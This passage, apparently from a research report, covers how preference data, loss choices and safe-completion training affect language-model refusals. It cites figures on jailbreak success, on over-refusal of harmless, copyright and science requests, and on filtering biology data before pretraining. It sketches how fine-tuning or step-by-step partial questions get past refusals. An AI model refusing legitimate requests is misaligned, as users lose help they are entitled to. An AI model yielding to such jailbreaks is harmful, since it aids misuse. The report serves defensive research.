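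In the random column, removing 30,000 pairs barely reduced compliance, which is the best evidence that particular pairs caused the behaviour. Swapping 30,000 labels at random, however, cut compliance by about a third, perhaps because it weakens DPO in general and leaves the model closer to its safer SFT version. With 30,000 swapped labels, the model's score on the GSM8K mathematics test fell from 72.5% to 68.2%, while removing the same number of pairs left it at 72.9%.

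A developer could also check which models wrote the preferred responses. Some of the 20 source models, including versions of InternLM and Gemma, were over-represented among the suspect pairs. When Xiao and Aranguri used a variant of their ranking to pick the four worst source models and removed all the data from those models, compliance fell to 1.17% with no drop in the mathematics score.

Using a language model as a judge of how toxic each response is worked well on a small scale. Removing the 3,000 pairs whose preferred response was most toxic relative to the rejected one cut compliance to 3.48%, lower than the activity-based ranking did by removing the same number. The judge cost about $500 for the whole dataset, compared with $30 for the activity-based ranking, but it needs no access to a model's internals. The judge would also have to count reciting a song as a possible problem, because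 lyrics are rarely toxic.

### Why one HarmBench score falls and the other rises

Bhalla and colleagues report that DPO on the Dolci preference data made models comply with more HarmBench requests. Ettinger and colleagues report that the HarmBench score of Olmo 3 7B Instruct rose from 87.7% to 94.3% after DPO on the same data. These results are compatible because the two studies measured different things.

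Ettinger and colleagues sent the 320 requests as written, while Bhalla and colleagues averaged scores on six versions of HarmBench, five of which wrap the requests in some form of jailbreak. Plain requests therefore make up only a sixth of that average. Even if the plain score rose by 6.6 points, as it did for Olmo 3, the average would fall if the five jailbreak scores dropped by a mean of more than 1.3 points. The 8.4-point drop on WildJailbreak makes that quite plausible.

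The models also differ. Bhalla and colleagues did their most detailed analysis on Llama 3.1 8B, which they trained on Dolci themselves. For Olmo 3, they started from the official SFT version but reran DPO, which can give somewhat different results. The scorers may also differ, because Ettinger and colleagues used WildGuard's harm label, while Bhalla and colleagues used the default scorer for each test in the Allen Institute's evaluation code.

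DPO on Dolci most likely strengthened Olmo 3's refusals of plain requests and weakened its refusals of disguised ones. Running the official SFT and DPO versions through all six forms of HarmBench, and reporting the results for each form separately, would show whether this is right.

### Changing the loss

Cherednichenko and Klypa left the pairs alone and changed the loss. Their method, Suan, adds two terms:

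L = −ln σ(ln π(y⁺|x) − ln π(y⁻|x) + τ) + β[ln cosh(r⁺/2) + ln cosh(r⁻/2)]

The first term compares the two responses without using the frozen copy, and it loses most of its effect once the preferred response is clearly more likely. Here τ is set to 1. In the second term, r⁺ and r⁻ are the log-ratios from the DPO loss. The function ln cosh grows as they move away from zero in either direction, so this term penalises the model for drifting from its earlier behaviour.

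DPO gives the same loss to log-ratios of +2 and −3 as to log-ratios of −1 and −6, because both pairs differ by 5. Suan's bracketed penalty is 1.29 for the first pair and 2.43 for the second, which makes training less likely to lower the probability of both responses.

Cherednichenko and Klypa compared Suan with DPO and two of its variants on eight families of open models, including Olmo 3 7B, using a preference dataset made for safety training. DPO and its variant SafeDPO made the models safest, but also made them refuse more harmless requests and give worse answers. They report that Suan came close to DPO on safety while avoiding most of these side effects. HarmBench was one of their four safety tests, but their main results do not break down HarmBench scores by type of request.

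A better loss does not correct a bad label, and Suan may be more sensitive to one. Its first term has the strongest effect when the model assigns the preferred response a much lower probability than the rejected one. A model that reliably refuses will do this when a label wrongly marks compliance as preferred over refusal.

Length could also cause trouble because the first term, as written, uses the probability of the whole response, which shrinks with every token. A 40-token refusal can be far more likely than a 400-token answer just because it is shorter. Suan would then learn almost nothing from a pair that correctly prefers the short refusal, even if the model would normally comply. DPO is less affected because it compares each response's probability with its probability under the frozen copy, and Lambert and colleagues also divided by length when they trained Tülu 3.

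### SFT, reasoning and preference pairs compared

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, September 2026) compared three ways of teaching refusal to the same base models: ordinary SFT, SFT on examples that include reasoning about whether a request is safe before the answer, and ORPO, a form of preference optimisation that needs no frozen copy of the model.

The table shows attack success rates on StrongREJECT, which applies several jailbreak styles to harmful requests, and on WildJailbreak. The last column gives the share of safe but alarming-sounding XSTest prompts that each model refused. Lower values are better throughout.

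| Model and method | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 34.3% | 47.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT with reasoning | 6.7% | 45.3% | 42.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ORPO | 1.2% | 21.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, SFT | 31.0% | 44.2% | 36.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, SFT with reasoning | 7.9% | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, ORPO | 0.0% | 3.4% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, SFT | 7.4% | 35.3% | 62.4% |
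| Qwen3 8B, SFT with reasoning | 4.3% | 36.6% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, ORPO | 3.8% | 18.8% | 32.0% |

ORPO had the lowest attack success rate on both tests for every model, and it refused fewer safe prompts than ordinary SFT did. Reasoning helped a lot on StrongREJECT for Llama and Gemma but made little difference on WildJailbreak.

The comparison is not fully controlled because the methods used different data. Both forms of SFT used 4,000 safety prompts and 16,000 ordinary ones. ORPO used 11,179 examples built from a safety dataset, so its training included far more harmful requests. This could account for much of its advantage. It may also explain why ORPO did worst on a small knowledge test with Llama, with 28.5% of questions answered correctly, compared with 35.5% after SFT.

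Nguyen and colleagues did not use HarmBench, so their results don't cover copyright requests or requests with a supplied passage. SFT with reasoning would be well worth testing on requests with a supplied passage, because GPT-oss-20b recognised many more hidden harmful aims when it reasoned for longer. Training examples that show how to work out what an instruction would produce from a given document could teach a model to do so routinely.

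### Pairs for copyright and contextual requests

None of these repairs has a published result for copyright or contextual requests alone. The Goodfire and Suan results include HarmBench but combine its request types, and Xiao and Aranguri took their test prompts from a collection of real users' prompts. The repairs may help with both gaps, but to be sure, a developer would have to add pairs for each and measure them separately.

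In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) label preference pairs using eight fixed, written rules instead of the usual judge's verdict. A language model first records simple facts about the prompt and each response, such as the topic, whether the user wants steps, and whether the response refuses. The rules then determine which response is better from those facts, so anyone can check why a pair got its label. After DPO on only 465 pairs, the model refused 85% of toxic prompts, but it also refused 41% of harmless prompts that resembled unsafe ones.

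Lyu and Rahmani's rules would handle both gaps badly. Their list of topics doesn't include copyright, so the model might well classify a request for lyrics as "benign", and the rules would then rank reciting the song above declining. For chemistry, the rules call for refusing any request for a method or steps, whether the procedure makes soap or a poison. Lyu and Rahmani did not design the rules for these cases, and such gaps are easy to see and fix when rules are written down. A rule for contextual requests would need to take into account what the passage describes, and a rule for copyright would need to cover the work's status and the length of the extract.

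The families of examples proposed for SFT can supply suitable pairs. The developer keeps the same prompts and adds a response to avoid.

| Prompt | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Paper on a hazardous procedure, with a request for beginner's steps | Decline and explain the topic in general terms | Begin to write the steps |
| Paper on a harmless procedure, with the same request | Write the steps | Refuse because the subject is chemistry |
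| Title of a protected song, with a request for the lyrics | Decline and offer a summary | Present real or invented lyrics |
| Title of a public-domain poem, with a request for the text | Give the poem | Refuse on copyright grounds |

Half of these pairs prefer an answer to a refusal. Without them, DPO could lower its loss simply by making refusals more likely everywhere.

Unlike SFT, preference optimisation needs a dataset that includes rejected responses, and nobody should publish a working hazardous procedure or a collection of song lyrics for that purpose. A short opening that agrees to the request and then stops may be enough, because the first few words largely determine whether a reply complies. Invented lyrics can replace real ones, and rejecting them also discourages the model from making up a song and presenting it as genuine. If a large model has memorised many songs, though, the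 developer may need to test privately whether the model also stops reciting the real ones.

The existing pairs also need checking, since new refusals will achieve little if older pairs reward reciting lyrics. SafeDPO handles unsafe pairs by swapping the responses if only the preferred one is unsafe and discarding the pair if both are. This rule depends on accurate safety labels, so applying it to the two gaps requires a labeller that reads the supplied passage and can recognise protected text.

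The number of pairs matters too. Four hundred pairs would make up 0.15% of a dataset as large as Dolci, and Bhalla and colleagues warn that groups making up around 0.1% of a dataset often have no noticeable effect. A developer would probably need a few thousand pairs, or a short extra round of DPO on the new pairs alone. The extra round needs fewer resources but is riskier. Lyu and Rahmani's model learned to refuse from a small set of safety pairs, and as a result it also refused a great many harmless prompts.

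## Keeping legitimate requests answered

A model can get a perfect HarmBench score by refusing everything, because HarmBench contains no harmless requests. Ettinger and colleagues tested K2-V2 70B Instruct, a fully open model from the LLM360 project, for comparison with Olmo 3. K2-V2 scored 99.7% on HarmBench, failing on about one of 320 requests, but it answered only 5.7% of the 250 harmless prompts in the WildJailbreak test set, or about 14.

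An average over several safety tests may not reveal that a model refuses legitimate requests. K2-V2's safety average was 88.5, the highest in a comparison that included Olmo 3 Think 32B. The published averages fit an equal weighting of six tests, in which the harmless WildJailbreak prompts count for only a twelfth. On that formula, a model that refused every prompt would score about 82, with 100% on four tests, 50% on WildJailbreak and 44% on XSTest. That is higher than the 69 scored by Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, a useful and widely adopted model.

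### Scoring refusals and answers together

A simple way to combine the two kinds of error is to subtract one refusal rate from the other:

D = share of harmful prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused

A model that refuses everything or answers everything scores 0, and one with perfect judgement scores 100. WildJailbreak suits this measure because its harmful and harmless prompts use the same jailbreak tactics, and Ettinger and colleagues applied WildGuard's refusal label to both. The table gives their results as percentages, with D calculated from them.

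| Model | HarmBench score | WildJailbreak, harmful refused | WildJailbreak, harmless answered | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-V2 70B Instruct | 99.7 | 99.6 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.3 | 12.6 | 100.0 | 12.6 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 73.5 | 25.6 | 99.7 | 25.3 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 89.7 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 64.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, after SFT | 87.7 | 80.9 | 88.1 | 69.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, after DPO | 94.3 | 72.5 | 96.4 | 68.9 |
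| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, after SFT | 90.5 | 83.5 | 86.9 | 70.4 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, after DPO | 93.9 | 51.5 | 99.6 | 51.1 |

K2-V2 has the best HarmBench score and the lowest D. It hardly distinguishes between harmful and harmless prompts of this kind, because it refuses almost all of them.

DPO made the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model more willing to answer any prompt that looks like a jailbreak, without making it worse at telling which ones are harmful. Its refusals of disguised harmful prompts fell by 8.4 points, but the share of harmless prompts it answered rose by 8.3 points, so D barely changed. DPO did make the 32-billion-parameter version worse at telling them apart. Its refusals of harmful prompts fell by 32 points, while its answers to harmless ones rose by less than 13.

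### What changed in Olmo 3.1

Between versions 3.0 and 3.1, Olmo 3 Think 32B's HarmBench failures fell from about 85 to about 33, while its refusals of harmless WildJailbreak prompts rose from about 1 in 250 to about 19 in 250. D more than doubled, so most of the change came from better distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, but legitimate users were also refused more often.

Ai2 resumed the reinforcement learning run that had produced version 3.0 and trained for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, reusing the same prompts. Ettinger and colleagues report that the run went from 750 steps to 2,300 and stopped because they had no more computing power available for it. The training prompts cover mathematics, coding, precise instructions and general chat, and the developers did not add a safety dataset.

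It is not clear why this made the model refuse more, but the chat data may be one cause. About 7,100 of the chat prompts come from the Tülu 3 SFT set, and a judge model scores replies to such prompts against a reference answer. About 12% of the original Tülu 3 set concerns safety or other requests that a model should not simply carry out. If those examples survived the filtering at the same rate as the rest, around 840 of them would remain, and many of their reference answers would be refusals. Each extra pass over the data would then reward refusing again. The data are public, so anyone could check this.

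Better reasoning is another possible explanation. Version 3.1 scored 20 points higher than 3.0 on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, and improved on several mathematics and logic tests. A model that reasons more carefully may detect more harmful aims, as GPT-oss-20b did when it reasoned for longer.

AIML-TUDA, a laboratory at the Technical University of Darmstadt, saw the same tendency on a smaller scale when it trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think for about one more pass over the model's reinforcement learning data. In the resulting unofficial model, *Olmo 3.1 7B Think*, the safety average rose from 70.7 to 74.5, while the score for open-ended chat fell from 52.1 to 41.6. AIML-TUDA published only the average for safety, so the effect on harmless prompts is unknown. The official 3.1 model also lost about 5 points on chat. More reinforcement learning on this mix therefore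 seems to raise safety scores, but developers who try it should check harmless requests and ordinary conversation at each stage.

The HarmBench totals don't show how much of the improvement was on copyright or contextual requests. If all 33 of version 3.1's failures were on one of these two kinds, it would still have failed on two-fifths of the requests of that kind.

### What the two common over-refusal tests cover

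XSTest has ten types of safe question, with 25 of each. Some use a word with two meanings, such as "coke". Others ask about a historical atrocity, the definition of a crime, violence in a video game or the personal details of a fictional character. Röttger and colleagues also slightly edited the safe questions to produce 200 unsafe ones, so that a model can't do well just by answering everything.

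Their results show that over-refusal can be concentrated in certain kinds of request. GPT-4 fully refused only 6.4% of the safe questions, but it refused 52% of those about fictional characters' private information. Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 24 of the 25 questions set in safe contexts such as games, although it mostly recognised that the context was safe. A model with a low overall rate of over-refusal could therefore still refuse many legitimate requests about copyright or chemistry.

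None of XSTest's ten prompt types covers copyright, and all its prompts are single sentences with no document supplied. A model could therefore refuse every request to recite a poem or summarise a chemistry paper and still get a perfect score.

The harmless half of WildJailbreak consists of prompts that look like jailbreaks because they use tactics such as invented scenarios and coded language. A model fails if it refuses one because it resembles an attack. In one example from *WildTeaming at Scale*, the user proposes code words for left-handed people and then asks why they might face bias at work.

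K2-V2's results show why developers need more than one test. It scored 87.9% on XSTest, close to Qwen3 32B's 89.6%. Even if all its errors were refusals of safe questions, it answered at least 78% of the safe ones. But on WildJailbreak, it refused nearly all the harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. A developer who used only XSTest would have missed those refusals, and one who used only WildJailbreak would have thought the model useless for ordinary questions.

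WildJailbreak's harmless prompts contain more text than XSTest's, but most of the extra text disguises the request. Neither test shows whether the model would help a chemist who pastes in a methods section and asks for a checklist without disguising the request, or a student who asks for a nineteenth-century poem.

### Controls for copyright requests

The best-documented controls for copyright are in *SHIELD* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which tested models that are now old. The study collected the openings of 50 best-selling books under copyright and 100 in the public domain, the lyrics of 100 popular songs, and the text of 100 public-domain poems. Half of the prompts asked for a text by title, and the other half gave only its first 50 words for the model to continue. The next table gives the percentage of prompts that each model refused, averaged over the two kinds of prompt.

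| Model | Protected books | Public-domain books | Protected lyrics | Public-domain poems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 75.0 | 75.0 | 87.0 | 81.0 |
| GPT-4o | 49.0 | 2.0 | 58.5 | 1.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.0 | 3.5 | 48.0 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.0 | 17.0 | 2.5 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Claude 3 Haiku refused requests for protected and public-domain books equally often, so a test with only protected works would have made it look like the best model here. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused requests for public-domain works more often than for protected ones. GPT-4o was the only model that distinguished well between protected and public-domain works for both books and songs, but it did so mainly when the prompt asked for the text by title. It refused 98% of requests by title for protected books and all of those for protected lyrics.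 When the prompt contained only an opening passage, it refused none of the requests for protected books and 17% of those for protected lyrics. The two open-weight models hardly refused any requests, whether the work was protected or in the public domain.

Liu and colleagues detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, so small differences mean little.

The pattern among closed models may have changed since then, because Anthropic's models almost never refused on copyright grounds in *ConfidenceBench*. But that test was not designed to compare protected works with free ones, and Mueller and colleagues' comparison of the two is also from 2024.

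A model that rarely refuses requests for public-domain works may still invent the text, so its refusal rate alone does not show how helpful it is. Mistral 7B and GPT-4o each refused 1.5% of the prompts for poems, but the average overlap between reply and original, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.17 for Mistral and 0.68 for GPT-4o.

The following controls use the labels proposed earlier for copyright requests.

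| Control | Example request | The reply passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Public-domain text | The full text of a famous nineteenth-century poem | It gives the poem and matches a reliable copy |
| Summary | The plot of a novel still under copyright | It covers the plot in new words |
| Short quotation | How a song's first line introduces its narrator | It discusses the line and quotes little else |

Public-domain works are mostly old, so a model could pass the poetry test by refusing anything that sounds modern. The set should therefore include recent text that is free to reproduce, such as Wikipedia articles and government reports with open licences. The requests to refuse should also include recent, copyrighted translations of old books.

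Short quotations belong in a separate column because people disagree about what is allowed. Summaries are less contentious. Liu and colleagues built a defence that checks a work's copyright status online, and designed it to let the model answer requests for a summary or the author's name.

### Controls for scientific requests

Several biology tests now include legitimate requests. BioTIER is one. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), a paper on the trade-off between usefulness and risk in biology assistants, cites two more datasets on refusal in biology. One of them, Kim's *Bio over-refusal dataset*, was an early version whose labels several human annotators still needed to check.

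*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) offers a measure of how far refusals spread from hazardous biology to nearby subjects:

selectivity = 1 − (refusal rate on harmless questions / refusal rate on hazardous questions)

The harmless questions come from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and the hazardous ones from WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to weapons. Selectivity is 0 if a model refuses both kinds at the same rate and 1 if it refuses only hazardous questions. A model that refuses 80% of hazardous questions and 20% of harmless ones has a selectivity of 0.75. Virology questions are a demanding control because they are close to the hazardous material, while history and law questions show whether refusals have spread to unrelated subjects.

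A model can score well on selectivity while refusing almost nothing. One that refuses 4% of hazardous questions and 1% of harmless ones also gets 0.75. The paper reports a separate score for the balance between safety and usefulness, and anyone who uses selectivity should also report both refusal rates.

Separate sets of harmless and hazardous questions can differ in difficulty, length and subject. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) uses benign, dual-use and malicious versions of the same task, which avoids much of this problem. Some models looked safe on average but behaved inconsistently across versions of one task, or changed their behaviour after a minor rewording. The held-out families proposed for SFT can serve as a similar test for requests with a supplied passage.

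### How safe-completion training works

Refusal training requires a yes-or-no decision about the prompt, but many scientific requests are hard to classify that way. Yuan and colleagues describe two prompts that ask for the same technical details about setting off a firework compound from a distance. OpenAI's o3, trained to refuse unsafe prompts, answered the neutrally worded one in full but flatly refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious.

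Their alternative, safe-completion training, shifts attention from the user's apparent intent to the content of the reply. It changes both SFT and reinforcement learning.

In the SFT stage, OpenAI adds to each prompt the written safety policy for its category and an instruction to consult the policy. A reasoning model then writes its reasoning and an answer. A judge model that can see the policy removes examples with unsafe answers. OpenAI trains the new model on the prompt without the policy, paired with the saved reasoning and answer, so the model has to learn to recall and apply the policy itself.

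The examples teach three kinds of response. The model answers harmless requests directly. When the policy restricts a subject but does not forbid it, the model gives general information without operational detail. When it cannot safely give even partial help, it declines, briefly explains why and suggests an alternative.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes its own replies. The reward is one judge model's safety score multiplied by another's helpfulness score. A reply earns helpfulness credit for doing what the user asked, but it can also earn credit for clearly explaining why the model will not help or for offering a useful alternative. The table uses invented scores to show how this might work for one dual-use question.

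| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full working procedure | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Mostly general, but with some details it should omit | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| General explanation and safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The general explanation scores higher than the full procedure. If the reward checked only whether the model correctly refused, the result would depend on how someone had classified the prompt. If they had classified it as safe, the full procedure could earn the highest reward.

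OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit behaviour. The policy once depended on whether a prompt sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, but now depends on whether the reply would provide "meaningful facilitation", which means making a harmful act materially easier. The model may give an overview of common car theft methods, but not targeted troubleshooting for a thief. If the user states a harmful aim, the model should refuse even general information that it would give to someone else.

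### Results against refusal training

In a controlled comparison, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in the type of safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI had trained with safe completions. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled comparison is better evidence about safe completions.

On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, the controlled safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on benign and malicious ones, though slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. Its safe replies to malicious prompts scored over a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score and a refusal with safety advice a higher one.

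The biology case study used 620 prompts. Answering many of them in full detail could help someone cause serious harm, while others only sound dangerous. In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training matched refusal training on safety and raised helpfulness by roughly half a point. GPT-5 Thinking did much better than o3 on both measures. Among replies that the grader judged unsafe, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

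Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy broadly agreed. They compared replies to 2,000 prompts, mostly with only the text to go on. They rated 90% of the controlled safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained reply more helpful in 30%.

These results come from OpenAI's own models, prompts and graders. They cover many kinds of harm and don't separate out requests that include a document. They are good evidence for the method in biology, but they don't show how well it would work on HarmBench's contextual requests.

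It is unclear whether any open model has adopted the full method. The public recipes for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 do not include it. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning uses a judge model for chat, but that judge gives only a single quality score, based on criteria such as relevance, accuracy and helpfulness. An open developer could add a second judge with a written safety policy and multiply the two scores. A version that needs less compute would use the combined score to choose the preferred and rejected responses for DPO, so that a careful general answer ranks above both a dangerous answer and a bare refusal.

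### When partial answers add up

The main objection to safe completions is that individually harmless answers can combine into harmful help. A user might ask for an overview of a procedure, then for the usual reasons it fails, then for the equipment that laboratories prefer. Each answer could be general enough to be allowed on its own. A refusal ends this process earlier, at least if the model refuses consistently.

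Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that attackers often begin by stating a respectable purpose and then push the model towards specifics. They reply that the reward penalises actionable detail wherever it appears, and that refusal-trained models also fail, often by giving the complete answer at once. The severity results support the last point. But both reward models score one final response at a time, and the published comparisons also grade responses individually, so they do not test whether a series of acceptable answers adds up to an unacceptable one.

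*OpenSafeIntent* found that abstract replies can also be unsafe. It found that some models given dual-use prompts failed to recognise that the request called for limits, while others recognised this but failed to keep to the limits as they wrote.

The objection is stronger when the user supplies a passage. The user already has the technical document, so a few general remarks about which step matters most could supply what it lacks. A safety judge that reads only the reply would find nothing specific in it, so the judge also needs to read the passage and assess what the user could do with both together. In long conversations, it should also consider all the earlier replies.

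Blanket refusal is still not the better policy, because a model that refuses every question about virology turns away teachers, nurses and researchers, and much of the general information is in textbooks. But a developer needs to test a safe-completion model on whole conversations before claiming that it withholds dangerous help. For the most dangerous subjects, where even a partial answer could help someone cause harm, refusing earlier may be worth turning away some legitimate users.

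### Comparing two models by category

The figures below are invented. They show how a developer might choose between two versions of a model after testing each kind of request with its own legitimate controls.

| Kind of request | A, harmful refused | A, legitimate answered | A, D | B, harmful refused | B, legitimate answered | B, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 97% | 95 | 96% | 96% | 92 |
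| Science with a supplied passage | 90% | 85% | 75 | 75% | 92% | 67 |
| Copyright | 90% | 40% | 30 | 70% | 88% | 58 |
| Average | 92.7% | 74.0% | 66.7 | 80.3% | 92.0% | 72.3 |

The rows for each kind of request are more useful than refusals of harmful requests alone, which favor A, or average D alone, which favors B. Model A handles scientific documents better, but it refuses most legitimate requests involving books and songs, probably because its copyright training has too few public-domain works and summaries. The developer could keep A's scientific examples, replace its copyright examples with B's and test again.

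D gives the two kinds of error equal weight, which is rarely right. Suppose one in 1,000 requests with a scientific document is harmful. In 100,000 such requests, A would help with 10 harmful ones and refuse 14,985 legitimate ones, while B would help with 25 harmful ones and refuse 7,992 legitimate ones. A would therefore prevent 15 more harmful replies than B but refuse about 7,000 more legitimate requests, or roughly 470 extra refusals for each harmful reply prevented. If one request in 100 were harmful, the ratio would be about 46 to one. A developer might accept either ratio to prevent help with a biological weapon, but would be unlikely to accept it to prevent the reproduction of a page of song lyrics.

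The number of controls also matters. With 100 legitimate scientific requests, the 7-point gap between 85% and 92% could be due to chance, because its margin of error is about 9 points. With 400 requests, the margin falls to about 4 points.

Dual-use requests do not fit either column, because the right reply may be neither a refusal nor a full answer. They need a separate row with two scores, one for whether the reply was safe and one for how much it helped. A model that refuses all of them would score well on safety and badly on helpfulness.

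## What refusal training leaves in a downloadable model

Refusal training changes what a model tends to output but leaves most of what it learned in pretraining in place. When OpenAI's GPT-4 began reciting copyrighted text less often in late 2023, it could still recite long passages from public-domain books. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) gives more direct evidence from GPT-4o, another closed model. Given a plot summary of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *Between the World and Me*, the standard model wrote a passage paraphrasing the book, while an altered version reproduced long stretches of the original.

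Users who can alter an open-weight model's parameters can undo its refusals. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a family of fully open models from Swiss public institutions, concludes that safety training alone cannot prevent access to dangerous information, so the developers also filtered the pretraining data. Refusals still protect against misuse by the many people who run a model as released.

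### Removing biology before pretraining

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the main test of filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, published at ICLR 2026. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with documents related to biological threats and some without.

To find these documents, the researchers had a language model extract 6,178 technical terms from relevant biology papers. A program then flagged every document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8.4% of the main pretraining data. The list was deliberately broad. In one check on a mixture of scientific papers and web pages, the program caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The strictest filter removed everything flagged. A milder one sent flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those it judged harmless.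 Building and running both steps added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with the biology questions in WMDP, which test knowledge rather than the ability to help make a weapon. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original multiple-choice questions, so they used two harder versions. One leaves out questions that other models could guess from the answer options alone. The other hides the options and compares the probability the model assigns to each answer. Random guessing scores about 25% on both.

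| Main pretraining | Final stage | Biology, options shown | Biology, options hidden | General tests, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list | Word list and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Word list and classifier | Word list and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The filtered models did no better than chance when the answer options were hidden, but they kept about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance when the options were shown, perhaps because they had learned general tricks for multiple-choice tests. General ability barely changed. The apparent gain from 56.1% to 57.9% comes almost entirely from one test, predicting the last word of a passage, so it is weak evidence that filtering improves a model.

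The general tests barely measure what biologists lose from the filtering. More than half of the flagged documents in that check were irrelevant to biological threats, and this kind of word list will also remove papers that medical students and vaccine researchers would want a model to know.

### How long the effect lasts

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models further on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. After 10,000 training steps, the models' biology scores had risen but were still well below the unfiltered model's. Earlier safeguards added in post-training had usually failed within several hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity when the model processes a targeted subject. It also weakened quickly when the researchers trained the model on unrelated encyclopedia articles, so a developer could remove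 it by accident. Training on the same articles did not change the filtered models' biology scores.

Three hundred million tokens is about 0.05% of the models' pretraining tokens. The 2026 version of *Deep Ignorance* acknowledges that this is not much training in absolute terms, and suggests that good data would be harder for an attacker to obtain than computing power. Producing the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. But how much expert material an attacker would need is unknown, and the experiment gives only a lower limit on what a determined attacker could recover.

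Other researchers are looking for longer-lasting methods. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and interrupted pretraining with steps that made the model worse at predicting such text. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. O'Brien and colleagues had tried a related approach, adding documents with false biology, but it did not clearly improve on filtering.

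Filtering can also remove individual tokens instead of whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) does this and preserves more of the model's harmless abilities. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the effect grew with model size, but that the largest model tested had 1.8 billion parameters. The models people worry about most are much larger.

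At least one leading open-weight developer now filters its training data, though for hacking and not biology. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot AI removed cyber-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 81.0% on the company's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the safety measures, and still beat its predecessor. The effect was much weaker than in *Deep Ignorance*. A capable model can probably infer a lot about hacking from general programming knowledge, which Moonshot chose to keep.

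### When the dangerous material is in the prompt

Filtering does not help much when the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then asked each question with and without the abstract. Filtered models did badly without the abstract, but with it they did well, as the unfiltered model did.

The same is true of a contextual request, because the model needs only reading ability and general science knowledge to work on the passage, and no developer would want to remove those. Some HarmBench requests also require background knowledge that the passage leaves out, such as which of several methods is easiest in practice, and a filtered model might answer these less well. The experiment did not test this because the abstracts contained the answers.

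Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models stopped them from answering most questions about a supplied abstract. But circuit breaking reacts to the subject of the text, so it would probably also hinder a virologist who wanted a summary of the same abstract. It also failed when the researchers combined further training with a supplied passage, as did every other defence they tested.

In a 2025 footnote, O'Brien and colleagues played this problem down, reasoning that someone who can find a dangerous document can read it without a model's help. O'Brien (2026) has since changed his mind. He points out that he can write code himself but still gets much more done with AI agents, and that an attacker with the right documents could benefit similarly. He now considers filtering alone insufficient for open-weight models and worries that the paper painted "a too rosy picture". I think the revised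 view is right, because the users in HarmBench's contextual requests already have the document and want the model to do the skilled work of adapting it.

Filtering also does not teach a model to decline. Two earlier studies removed toxic and other harmful text from pretraining data, and after safety training the models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can remove knowledge but not a propensity to comply. A precise scientific fact comes from a small number of documents, so a model trained without them doesn't learn it. But a model can be willing to comply with harmful requests without knowing any particular fact, and it may need some exposure to harmful material to recognise such material. This conjecture fits the results for both kinds of filtering.

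The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that whether a piece of training data is harmful depends on its context. A filter has to keep or remove a virology paper before anyone has asked a question about it, so it can't take the user's instruction into account, as a model trained to refuse at least can.

### Reducing memorised text before post-training

A model's memory of a song is more like its knowledge of a scientific fact than a behavioural tendency. It comes from particular training documents, so fully open projects can reduce recitation in several ways before post-training begins.

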